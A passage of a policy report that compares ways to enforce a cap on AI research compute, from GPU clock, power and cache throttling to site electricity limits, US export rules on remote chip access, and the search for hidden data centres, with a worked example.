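Operators can already slow a GPU by limiting its clock or its power. A clock limit fixes how many cycles per second the computing cores run. A power limit sets a maximum in watts, and the chip lowers its clock whenever it would otherwise draw more. Power falls faster than speed because a slower clock also lets the chip run at a lower voltage. Most research on these settings therefore aims to save electricity, but its measurements also show how well the settings would work as a compute cap.

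In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, on four older Nvidia chips (A100s). When they lowered the clock speed by 17%, from its maximum of 1,410 MHz (million cycles per second) to 1,170 MHz, training took 18% longer and used 22% less energy. At 1,290 MHz, it took 5% longer and used 9% less energy. The A100's clock goes down to 210 MHz, so an operator could slow this kind of training drastically.

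The effect of a clock limit also depends on the number of chips. If each job needs 22% less energy, the same electricity supply can power 28% more training, provided the developer buys about 50% more chips to make up for the lower speed. A developer with plenty of money but too little electricity could therefore train more under a clock limit than it did before.

Power limits have less predictable effects. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson et al., 2026) reports on 131 half-hour training jobs run on up to 32 H200s, which normally draw up to 700 watts each, with limits as low as 200 watts. The percentage drop in power was always larger than the percentage drop in speed, by a factor of 1.1 to 2.7. For dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the median factor was 1.27, so a 30% cut in power would slow training by roughly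 24%. For fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the median was 2.1, and the same cut would slow the work by about 14%.

A power limit slows some programs more than others because it slows these chips' computing cores but leaves the memory at full speed. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) tested the two extremes in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*. Large matrix multiplications, which keep the cores busy, lost about 10% of their speed for each 100 watts the limit was lowered from 700 to 500 watts. A program that mostly moved data in and out of memory ran at full speed on an H100 limited to 200 watts. On an H200, the same program exceeded a 200-watt limit, drawing about 250 watts.

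The chip's operator controls both settings. According to NVIDIA's manual for its management tool, changing either one requires administrator rights, which a developer has on its own machines. The chip records how long a power limit has slowed its clock, and an auditor could ask for that record. But the manufacturer would have to put the limit in firmware or circuits that the owner cannot change to make the cap binding.

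### Work that a slower clock barely affects

A language model first processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time. During prompt processing, the chip does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it reads from memory. During generation, it has to read the weights again for every new token and does little arithmetic with them, so the cores spend much of their time waiting for data. Slowing the cores therefore delays prompt processing much more than token generation.

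Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, measured token generation on an H200. In most of their tests the chip drew less than 300 watts, and power limits from 280 to 700 watts changed its speed by less than 3%. The lowest limit slowed the chip substantially, by up to 44%, only when it generated long answers to many requests at once. The models had only about 4 billion weights, and the software left the chip idle between steps, so a well-optimised commercial service would probably reach the limit more often.

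The slowdown can also be abrupt. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a test on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in which a single request ran equally fast at 400, 500 and 600 watts. At 300 watts, it ran 3.1 times slower and used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400. A regulator who specified only a wattage would have little idea what speed to expect.

A clock limit does even less to slow reinforcement learning, which combines token generation with a lot of waiting. In the Nvidia study *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) used separate groups of chips to generate rollouts and to train on them. In one test they lowered the generating chips' clock by 24% and the training chips' clock by 39%, and the whole process slowed by 0.4%. In another they lowered the training chips' clock by 59%, and the process slowed by 1.4%.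 The training chips had been spending time waiting for rollouts, and at a lower clock they used that time to work.

Sharma and colleagues were looking for settings that saved energy without reducing speed, so these are favourable cases. A deep enough cut in clock speed would slow any process, but a moderate limit would slow pretraining almost in proportion while hardly affecting reinforcement learning. A developer under such a limit would have a good reason to shift its research towards reinforcement learning.

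### Restricting the chip's memory instead

In July 2026, Ma and Forzani of Princeton University proposed a more selective way to slow a chip (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*). They intended it for cases where an AI system might be misbehaving but this is too uncertain to justify shutting down the whole chip, rather than as a compute cap. Their limits would have several levels, and software on the machine could not access them.

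The proposal relies on how a GPU stores data. The GPU's main memory is large but relatively slow. A smaller, faster store called the L2 cache sits between main memory and the computing cores, and all the cores use it. Each core also has its own small working area, called shared memory because the threads running on that core share it. If the data a core needs is already in the L2 cache or shared memory, the core doesn't have to fetch it from main memory.

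Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 in detail and tried ten ways of restricting it. They cut each resource in steps to as little as an eighth of its normal level, or lengthened delays to as much as eight times normal. For the four methods they selected, the table shows how much speed the chip lost under the strongest restriction, how many flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) each method would add, and how long the chip took to settle at its new speed during prompt processing.

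| Restriction | Loss in prompt processing | Loss in token generation | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | 57 microseconds |
| Longer cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not reported |
| Lower cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 4–5 microseconds |
| Fewer simultaneous shared-memory accesses | 63% | 17% | None | 4 microseconds |

The first two rows show nearly opposite patterns. Prompt processing multiplies large blocks of numbers and reuses the same data many times, so it benefits from a big cache. With a smaller cache, the chip keeps discarding data it soon needs again and has to fetch it from main memory. A longer delay does little harm because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do while it waits.

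Token generation reuses little of the data it reads, so losing cache space barely affects it. But it also does too little arithmetic to keep the cores busy during each extra delay. As a service handles more requests together, its token generation begins to behave like prompt processing. In the simulations, this happened at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens per step.

Ma and Forzani also tested slower clocks for parts of the chip. Slowing the internal network that connects the cores to the cache cut prompt processing by 87%, more than any other restriction, but it also cut token generation by 59%. They rejected clock limits as too blunt for their purpose.

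### Credits, circuits and response time

The cache-bandwidth limiter works by issuing credits. A counter advances by one each cycle and, when it reaches a set number, adds a credit and starts again. The cache needs a credit to send a piece of data to the cores. If it has none, the data waits in a small buffer.

Ma and Forzani call this a token bucket, but it is an extremely small one, because the circuit has room for only one saved credit. If the limiter issues a credit every eight cycles, the most the cache can send in *t* cycles is

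1 + *t* ÷ 8

or 101 responses in 800 cycles. A chip that has been idle for an hour can therefore send only one response ahead of schedule. This makes the limiter very strict about speed, but like a lower clock, it places no limit on the total. A usage licence works the other way round, since the chip can use its allowance at any speed but cannot exceed it.

The circuits would be small. All four restrictions together add about 26,000 flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors each, that is less than a million transistors, compared with 400 million for the 10,000 security blocks in Petrie's licensing design. The flip-flop count leaves out the circuits that would check whether an order to slow down was genuine, which is most of what Petrie's blocks are for.

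The response would also be fast. Shrinking the cache takes the longest, because old data remains usable until new data replaces it. At the deepest cut, the chip needed about 80,000 cycles to settle:

80,000 ÷ 1.41 billion cycles per second ≈ 57 microseconds

Ma and Forzani mistakenly give this as about 50 milliseconds, nearly a thousand times the correct figure, which makes their design look worse than it is. Braga and colleagues found that an ordinary clock change on a real A100 takes 8.4 milliseconds on average. Any of these times would be short enough for a compute cap covering weeks or months.

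### Slowing some kinds of work and not others

Ma and Forzani wanted the chip to remain useful for other purposes, so they tested the same restrictions on six programs unrelated to language models, from areas such as scientific computing and graphics. The three cache restrictions slowed these programs far less than they slowed the targeted language-model work. The shared-memory restriction did the same, except for a physics simulation that also depends on shared memory. Switching off computing cores slowed almost everything.

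A compute cap has to distinguish research from customer service, and both use language models. A smaller cache might help. Training, like prompt processing, pushes many tokens through a model in parallel, so a smaller cache should affect both in much the same way. If so, cutting the cache to an eighth of its size would reduce training to about a fifth of its normal speed but slow token generation by only 3%.

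Customers would still notice the slowdown. If a service spends a fifth of its chip time on prompts and the rest on generating answers, processing prompts at a fifth of the normal speed would increase the chip time for the same requests by about 82%. A company could avoid most of this increase by processing prompts on separate, unrestricted chips. The restricted chips would be good for generating answers and poor for training, similar to the chips in Lucid's pods. But they would still generate rollouts at nearly full speed, so this method has the same gap for reinforcement learning as a clock limit.

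All of this is an extrapolation to training, because the Princeton study simulated only the main calculations involved in answering requests. The chip it modeled is several generations old. Ma and Forzani expect the pattern to hold on newer chips, which have the same basic memory layout, but the exact losses could differ. For three full-sized language models, they estimated the overall slowdown by adding up the times of separately simulated steps. For the longest steps, they simulated only the beginning and scaled up the result.

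Ma and Forzani also argue that developers could not recover much speed by rewriting their software, since the programs they tested already adapt well to different hardware. This is plausible for an emergency lasting hours. Under a cap lasting months, a developer would have time and a strong incentive to tune its software for a small cache. Ma and Forzani don't test how much speed that would recover.

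Deciding when to slow the chip is a separate problem that the study leaves to others. It briefly mentions two possible triggers, a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour and a signed order from a trusted authority. The detector depends on advances in understanding what AI models are doing. The signed order needs a protected key and someone to hold it, as usage licences do. A permanent restriction would need no trigger, but the chip could then never run at full speed for permitted training.

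### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to slow one kind of work on a general-purpose chip before. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards intended for video games. Miners earned money by repeating a particular calculation as fast as possible, and their speed was called the hash rate. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* reported that the RTX 3060, due on sale that February, would detect the mining calculation and halve its speed, while games would run normally. Nvidia announced a separate line of products for miners at the same time, so it had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart.

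An Nvidia spokesman told the hardware site TechPowerUp that a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card), the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. But shortly after the launch, a test version of the driver restored full mining speed, according to KitGuru's *Lite Hash Rate RTX 3060 tested, Ethereum mining performance halved*. Nvidia had released it by accident and withdrew it, but TechPowerUp reported that copies had already spread among miners.

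Nvidia tried again in May, extending the limit to newly made versions of three more cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (*A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). A revised RTX 3060 also mined at half speed when a Chinese site tested it. Cards that people had already bought did not change. The limit eventually covered the whole RTX 30 series except the top model, the RTX 3090.

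Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter* reports that developers of mining software soon got around the second version of the limiter too, and later restored full speed. The limiter was meant to slow Ethereum mining, but it slowed all mining that relied heavily on memory.

Nvidia dropped the limiter in October 2022, about 20 months after announcing it. The main reason for the limit had disappeared on 15 September, when Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining (Shacknews, *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs*). The new driver's release notes did not mention the change (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*, 2022). PC Gamer tested one card on a similar currency and found that the new driver raised its hash rate by more than a third, but mining was still not close to profitable (*Nvidia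 kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*). TechPowerUp credited falling cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's switch, not the limiter, with ending miners' demand for cards.

Mining should have been easy to limit because it repeats one publicly known calculation. AI training uses many different programs that developers constantly change, and some of it is indistinguishable from running models for customers. Nvidia also designed the chip, firmware and driver itself, yet it still released the software that undid its first limit. A chip that blocks unapproved or withdrawn software would reduce the damage from such a mistake, but only if the manufacturer noticed the mistake before many owners had installed the software.

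The comparison with Nvidia is too pessimistic in one respect. Nvidia sold its cards to the public and had no right to inspect how buyers used them, and buyers faced no penalty for removing the limit. A regulator capping a few AI companies could send inspectors into their data centres, compare the chips' speed with their electricity use, and prosecute a company that tampered with the chips.

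## Limiting electricity and the number of chips held

A regulator who doesn't trust anything inside the chip can limit a site's electricity and the number of chips a company holds. Neither limit depends on the developer's software, and inspectors can check them with a meter and an inventory. But the limits work only for the sites and chips that the regulator knows about.

### How much computing a megawatt allows

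Koopmanschap and Barten equate ten megawatts with 10,000 H100s, or about one kilowatt per chip. At 40% utilisation, one kilowatt-hour therefore allows

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size needs about 700 megawatt-hours of electricity, which a ten-megawatt site uses in three days. A limit in megawatts caps only the rate at which a site uses electricity. A regulator could cap the total with a limit in megawatt-hours per quarter.

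A limit on electricity or on the number of chips loosens when developers get more computing from each watt, mainly by buying newer chips. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which a cluster of 80 H100s had 60 kilowatts, or 750 watts per chip. A cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultras, a newer Nvidia chip, had 130 kilowatts, or about 1,350 watts per chip. If the newer chip is 2.5 times as fast, the same electricity supports almost 40% more computing.

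A developer could also run its chips at slower clock speeds, which in A100 tests by Braga and colleagues saved enough energy for 28% more training on the same supply. It could also use less power for cooling and other overheads. If a 100-megawatt site cut these from 25 megawatts to 10, it would have 20% more power for chips. A developer that made all three gains could do more than twice as much training under the same limit.

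A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to offset this. Limiting the number of chips as well would block part of the gain, because a developer that slows its chips needs more of them to do the same work.

### What the electricity meter misses

Like a chip's meter, a site's electricity meter can't distinguish rollouts from serving customers, and it records only the total for all the site's jobs. A limit on the site therefore restricts serving customers as well as research, and the company decides which to slow.

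A large, steady electricity load doesn't prove that a site is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run day and night. The US has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, and some draw as much as 500 megawatts each.

The meter can also miss electricity that doesn't come from the grid. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists batteries and paired generators among the ways a data centre can reduce its use of grid power. A site that switched to either would appear to comply with a limit on grid power while its chips kept running. To enforce a compute cap, the meter has to be placed between the machines and every source of power.

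### Slowing some jobs and sparing others

A power limit doesn't have to slow every job equally. *Thunderbolt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Google had run in several data centres over two years. It let Google install 9% to 25% more servers than its electrical equipment could supply if they all ran at full power. Circuit breakers tolerate an overload for a few seconds to tens of minutes before cutting off thousands of machines at once, so the system had to act within that time.

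Thunderbolt reads the power meters every second. If power exceeds 98% of the equipment's limit, it cuts batch jobs, such as web indexing and model training, to 1% of the processor time they were using. It does this with the same Linux quotas that cap groups of programs. As power falls, the jobs speed up again, and Thunderbolt cuts them less sharply if power passes 96% of the limit. Programs that answer users are exempt, even when they run on the same machines as batch jobs. In tests on working clusters, power dropped substantially in about two seconds, and the slowest reads from an exempt storage service took no longer than usual.

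Some power use can't be cut this way, including that of exempt programs, idle machines and cooling. Google limits the number of servers so that the supply can always cover this use. A developer that used more power than a cap allowed just to serve its customers couldn't comply by slowing research.

Thunderbolt's instructions also expire within 20 seconds unless the system renews them, so a machine that loses contact returns to full speed. This prevents a network fault from leaving machines slow unnecessarily. A compute cap would need the opposite default, with machines staying slow until they received permission to speed up.

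Thunderbolt controlled ordinary processors. In May 2025, the company Emerald AI tested a similar approach on 256 A100s in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that on two days, when local grid demand peaked, the company's software cut the cluster's power by 25% and held it there for three hours, as required. The software could lower the chips' power limits, pause jobs or give a job fewer chips.

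Each job in Phoenix had a label that allowed it to lose up to 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its average speed. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job lost more than its label allowed. In one mix of jobs, 14 of the 32 machines were answering requests and could not lose any speed. If all the machines drew equal power, the other 18 would have to cut their power use by 44% to reduce the total by 25%.

A regulator capping research would also want to slow training without affecting customers, but a developer could falsify these labels as easily as the ones a scheduler uses.

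The Phoenix team had also measured each job's power use in advance. In a later trial in London, the software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. National Grid and EPRI, an energy research institute, sent the cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultras 22 requests over five days, some without warning. The requests contained more than 200 power targets, and Williams and colleagues report that the cluster met them all. It cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one test, and by 10% to 40% for two to ten hours in others. High-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed. The jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch requests, so the trial didn't measure the effect on customers waiting for answers.

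Williams and colleagues also tested how work moves between sites, using 80 H100s in Virginia and 80 in Illinois. When they limited the Virginia chips to 375 watts each for three hours, about 10% of Virginia's simulated customer requests moved to Illinois, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Answers in Virginia started about 30 milliseconds later. Moving work between sites is useful to a grid operator with a local shortage, but it means a compute cap has to cover all of a company's sites.

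More trials are under way. EPRI (2026) listed nine demonstration sites in February. The same month, CPower (2026), which manages flexible electricity demand, announced that servers with Nvidia's B200 chips had used up to 75% less electricity in a test. Its announcement doesn't give the number of chips or how long the reduction lasted.

All of these reductions were temporary. Colangelo and colleagues cite research on data centres that cut their power by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year, which would reduce their annual electricity use by only

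25% × 200 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.6%

Jobs that slow down in the afternoon can catch up overnight, but they couldn't under a cap lasting months. The trials are therefore good evidence that operators can control power precisely, but not that the jobs could tolerate a permanent cut.

### Texas can order large users to cut back

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, lets a government order this kind of reduction. It covers large users that connect to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025, unless they are critical services. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that utilities may cut these users' supply when the state has to disconnect customers to protect the grid. Utility Dive reports that the law also sets up a voluntary programme for users of at least 75 megawatts. Participants get at least 24 hours' notice, according to Foley &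 Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

The utility can enforce the mandatory cut from outside the site, without the data centre's software. But the law is meant to protect the grid, and a data centre may be able to comply without computing less. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) lets the grid operator require large users either to start their backup generators or to reduce their load, so a site with enough of its own generation could keep every chip running. COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas summary of the law, notes that these generators must be able to supply at least half of the site's demand.

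Texas has set a precedent for ordering data centres to draw less power from the grid in an emergency, but a compute cap would need a law that applied all the time and counted electricity from every source.

### Twelve million units of processing performance

The US limits the supply of AI chips to some countries, and since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted renting them out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a supplier to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows the data centre gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The listed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of them.

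A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, this is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the H100 processes them twice as fast. ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covers Chinese technology, also puts the limit at 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of 750 H100s or H200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but counts the same, because the measure doesn't include memory.

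At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days and nearly 10²⁵ in a year. A January 2025 rule would have been looser. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have let each buyer receive 26.9 million units (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The government never enforced it, and the new rule rescinds it.

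The November rule requires a licence above a threshold, so it works as a cap only when BIS refuses a licence, which it will decide case by case. The rule adds together the chips at "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work as a single system. But a company that rents a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres may stay below the threshold at every one.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later starts providing this much computing to companies from listed countries. The rule also counts access through intermediaries, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says can include a customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

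If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This encourages suppliers to request the information and data centres to provide it.

### Exemptions and enforcement

The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption could be large. ChinaTalk notes that one customer, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. The same kinds of chips can rank videos and train models, so BIS would need workload records to confirm that a customer was only ranking videos. A chip limit that exempts some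 uses therefore requires the same evidence of purpose as a scheduler or an audit.

The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use. Sales to buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

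Data centres that were already providing this much computing to companies from listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Operators that continue without one would "face future export restrictions", a penalty quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They would have trouble buying new chips, but the chips they already had would still work.

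The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

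Past enforcement is another reason for doubt. The Singapore company Megaspeed, which gives Chinese companies access to chips in Southeast Asia, is under criminal investigation in the US and has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the new rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk doubts that the department will. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

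ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute it could use to train its most advanced models. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of the rented compute that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five to six months. ChinaTalk calls its figures illustrative, and about half of the spread in its results comes from uncertainty over how much the rule will stop.

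### Chips that no other cap covers

Except for a usage licence, which can stop any chip built to require one, every cap depends on knowing where the chips are.

Koopmanschap and Barten think regulators could keep track of new chips because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, governments could halt production. For chips already under supervision, the last resort is to switch off power to the building that houses them.

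Finding hidden chips is harder. Large data centres need cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images missed four data centres, all smaller than ten megawatts. A one-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on many shops and offices.

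The level of a cap therefore determines whether satellites can help enforce it. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish a run in one year, assuming 40% utilisation and one kilowatt per chip.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power | Chance of finding the site from its cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 80 kilowatts | Almost none |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 0.8 megawatts | Low |
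| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 8 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 80 megawatts | High, unless the owner hides it |

Satellites would therefore be somewhat useful for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the level in Aguirre's example, but almost useless for the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Electricity records could narrow the search, but an owner can generate power on site. There are also many data centres to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above ten megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Whistleblowers might help more, although a small site has fewer employees who could report it.

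### Whether the search would fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as a cap gets lower, this search will fail before the other parts of enforcement do. The physical part of their argument is strong, and it gets stronger as hardware improves. A site's cooling reveals how much heat it produces but not how much computing it does. If chips did twice as much computing per watt, a ten-megawatt site could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five months instead of nearly ten.

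The ten-megawatt figure is less certain because it comes from a single open-source test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the test used known data centres, whose owners may have had no reason to hide them.

Their estimate of how many chips could be hidden looks optimistic. They cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and they expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI identified the facilities for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. A known owner could hide some of its chips, so a regulator would need an inventory of locations as well as owners.

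Whether the search fails before supervision does also depends on what supervision must achieve at the known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider supervision reliable partly because inspectors can shut a building down completely. That would enforce a ban on AI computing, but a cap on research is supposed to let the site keep serving customers. If the regulator can't tell research from serving customers, supervision has already failed, however high the cap is.

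A large company could hide more compute among its known chips than at a secret site. Suppose it has 500,000 H100-equivalents and its auditors can be wrong by 6% of the total, the error that Dean and Larsen think is achievable. The company could then use 30,000 chips for undeclared research in buildings that inspectors visit regularly, three times as many as a ten-megawatt site holds. For a domestic cap on a few such companies, checking the known chips probably deserves more effort than searching for hidden ones. Under a treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 80 hidden chips would be enough to break it, so the search would probably fail first, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect.

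If regulators tracked every new chip, the stock of hidden chips could not grow after a cap began. But buyers who expected a cap could hide chips beforehand, so the inventory has to start early. Malaysia may soon have part of such an inventory. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors could then compare the two figures, since a site that uses far less electricity than its declared chips need may have moved some of them elsewhere.

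## A worked comparison of one cap at every point

An invented company makes it easier to compare the enforcement points. It has 100,000 H100s, and a regulator lets it spend 20% of its compute on capabilities R&D. Over two weeks, that allows

100,000 chips × 336 hours × 20% = 6.72 million GPU-hours

out of a total of 33.6 million. At 40% utilisation, the research allowance comes to almost 10²⁵ FLOP every two weeks.

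The comparison starts by assuming that researchers always want exactly 20,000 chips and that customers and other permitted users can use the remaining 80,000. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as capabilities R&D, that the company labels its jobs honestly, and that it has no other chips.

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of whether customers could fill 80,000 chips. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of its compute spending went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free users account for up to 7%. If the invented company started with the same split, the cap would free up to 46,000 chips, and the company would have to serve about 2.4 times as much as before to fill them with customers' requests. Anthropic says its customers already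 want more compute than it has, so some of the demand exists, though probably not all of it at today's prices.

### The same 20% at six points

A scheduler quota of 20,000 chips leaves the other 26.88 million GPU-hours available for permitted work. Its weakness is that an administrator can lift it. Lifting it for one day would give researchers another 80,000 chips, or 1.92 million GPU-hours, which is 29% of their two-week allowance.

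Audited records also leave the other 80% usable, but the auditor can't be sure of the total. If the audit error is 6% of all compute, the uncertainty is

33.6 million × 6% ≈ 2.02 million GPU-hours

and a company that reports 20% could be using 26%. A regulator could lower the reported limit to 14% to be safe. Honest researchers would then lose 2.02 million GPU-hours, although customers could use the chips instead.

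In the network, 20,000 chips keep their fast links and the other 80,000 form 1,111 pods of 72, with eight chips left over. Steady demand loses nothing. But suppose researchers want 10,000 chips in the first week and 30,000 in the second. Their average is still 20,000, so a cap on total use would allow it. The network gives them only 20,000 in the second week, and they lose

10,000 chips × 168 hours = 1.68 million GPU-hours

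or a quarter of their allowance. The fast-linked chips they didn't need in the first week can serve customers in the meantime, so these chips need not sit idle. Research that fits inside a pod escapes the limit altogether.

Large runs would still be impractical inside pods. If pods make training take about 370 times as many GPU-hours, as Lucid Computing conservatively estimates, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on a model ten times the current frontier size would take 26 billion GPU-hours, or 37 years even on 80,000 of the faster chips in Lucid's example. However, pods of 72 may be too small for this company. Lucid chose that number for newer chips with more memory, and 72 H100s have 5.76 terabytes in total, slightly less than the weights of Lucid's six-trillion-weight model need. Larger pods would let more research fit inside.

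An on-chip meter can't distinguish research from customer service, so it can guarantee the 20% limit on research only by holding all use to 6.72 million GPU-hours. If every chip gets an equal licence, each can work for 67 hours in the two weeks. Losing the other 26.88 million GPU-hours would cost the company $54 million to $108 million every two weeks, at the $2 to $4 per GPU-hour that Lucid uses as an illustration. A regulator who trusted the company to keep using 66% of its compute for research could instead set the meter at 30%, but the company could then shift the whole 30% to research.

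Developers that use chips from several manufacturers would be harder to meter. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. All four would have to build a meter that the regulator accepted.

Slowing every chip to a fifth of its speed also removes four fifths of the company's computing, but with different side effects. Jobs continue without losing unsaved work, but customers wait longer for answers. The chips would still record 33.6 million GPU-hours, so a cap measured in GPU-hours would appear to have had no effect. If the regulator slowed only the clock, work that depends mainly on memory, including many rollouts, would slow much less than the rest.

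A power cap would cut the site's draw from about 100 megawatts to 20. Limiting each chip's power might not be enough, because the H200s that Colangelo and colleagues tested went down to 200 of their usual 700 watts, or 29%. The company would probably have to switch machines off, and it could choose the ones serving customers. It could also buy more efficient chips. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips draws about 120 kilowatts, according to TechInsights' *Blackwell Pod Brings Exascale to a Rack*. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 20 megawatts could support almost 30,000 H100-equivalents, before allowing for cooling.

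The table gives the results for two weeks. The deployment times exclude the time needed to pass a law, and those for schedulers, records and power are rough estimates.

| Enforcement point | What it limits | Permitted work lost (GPU-hours) | Main type of evasion | Time to deploy | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler quota | Research jobs with correct labels | Almost none | Lifting the quota or mislabelling jobs | Days | The company's administrators |
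| Audited records | Research, to within 6% of all compute | None, or 2.0 million with a safety margin | Misclassified work and outside compute | Months | The auditor and whoever keeps the logs |
| Slow links between pods | The size of training runs | None if demand is steady, 1.7 million in the uneven example | Research that fits inside a pod | Weeks to months, but untested | Whoever installs and guards the equipment |
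| On-chip meter | All use of the chip | 26.9 million | Tampering with the chip or its firmware | A year for firmware, over five for new chips to spread | Chip makers and the holder of the licence key |
| Slower chips | The speed of all arithmetic | About 26.9 million | Work that a slower clock barely affects | Minutes as a setting, a year or more as a lock | The company, or the chip maker if there is a lock |
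| Power cut | Electricity at the site | About 26.9 million | Efficient chips and private generators | Hours, if the utility can already do it | The utility and whoever reads the meter |

The one-year estimate for firmware comes from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) and applies only to chips that already have the necessary security features.

### The assumption that reverses the order

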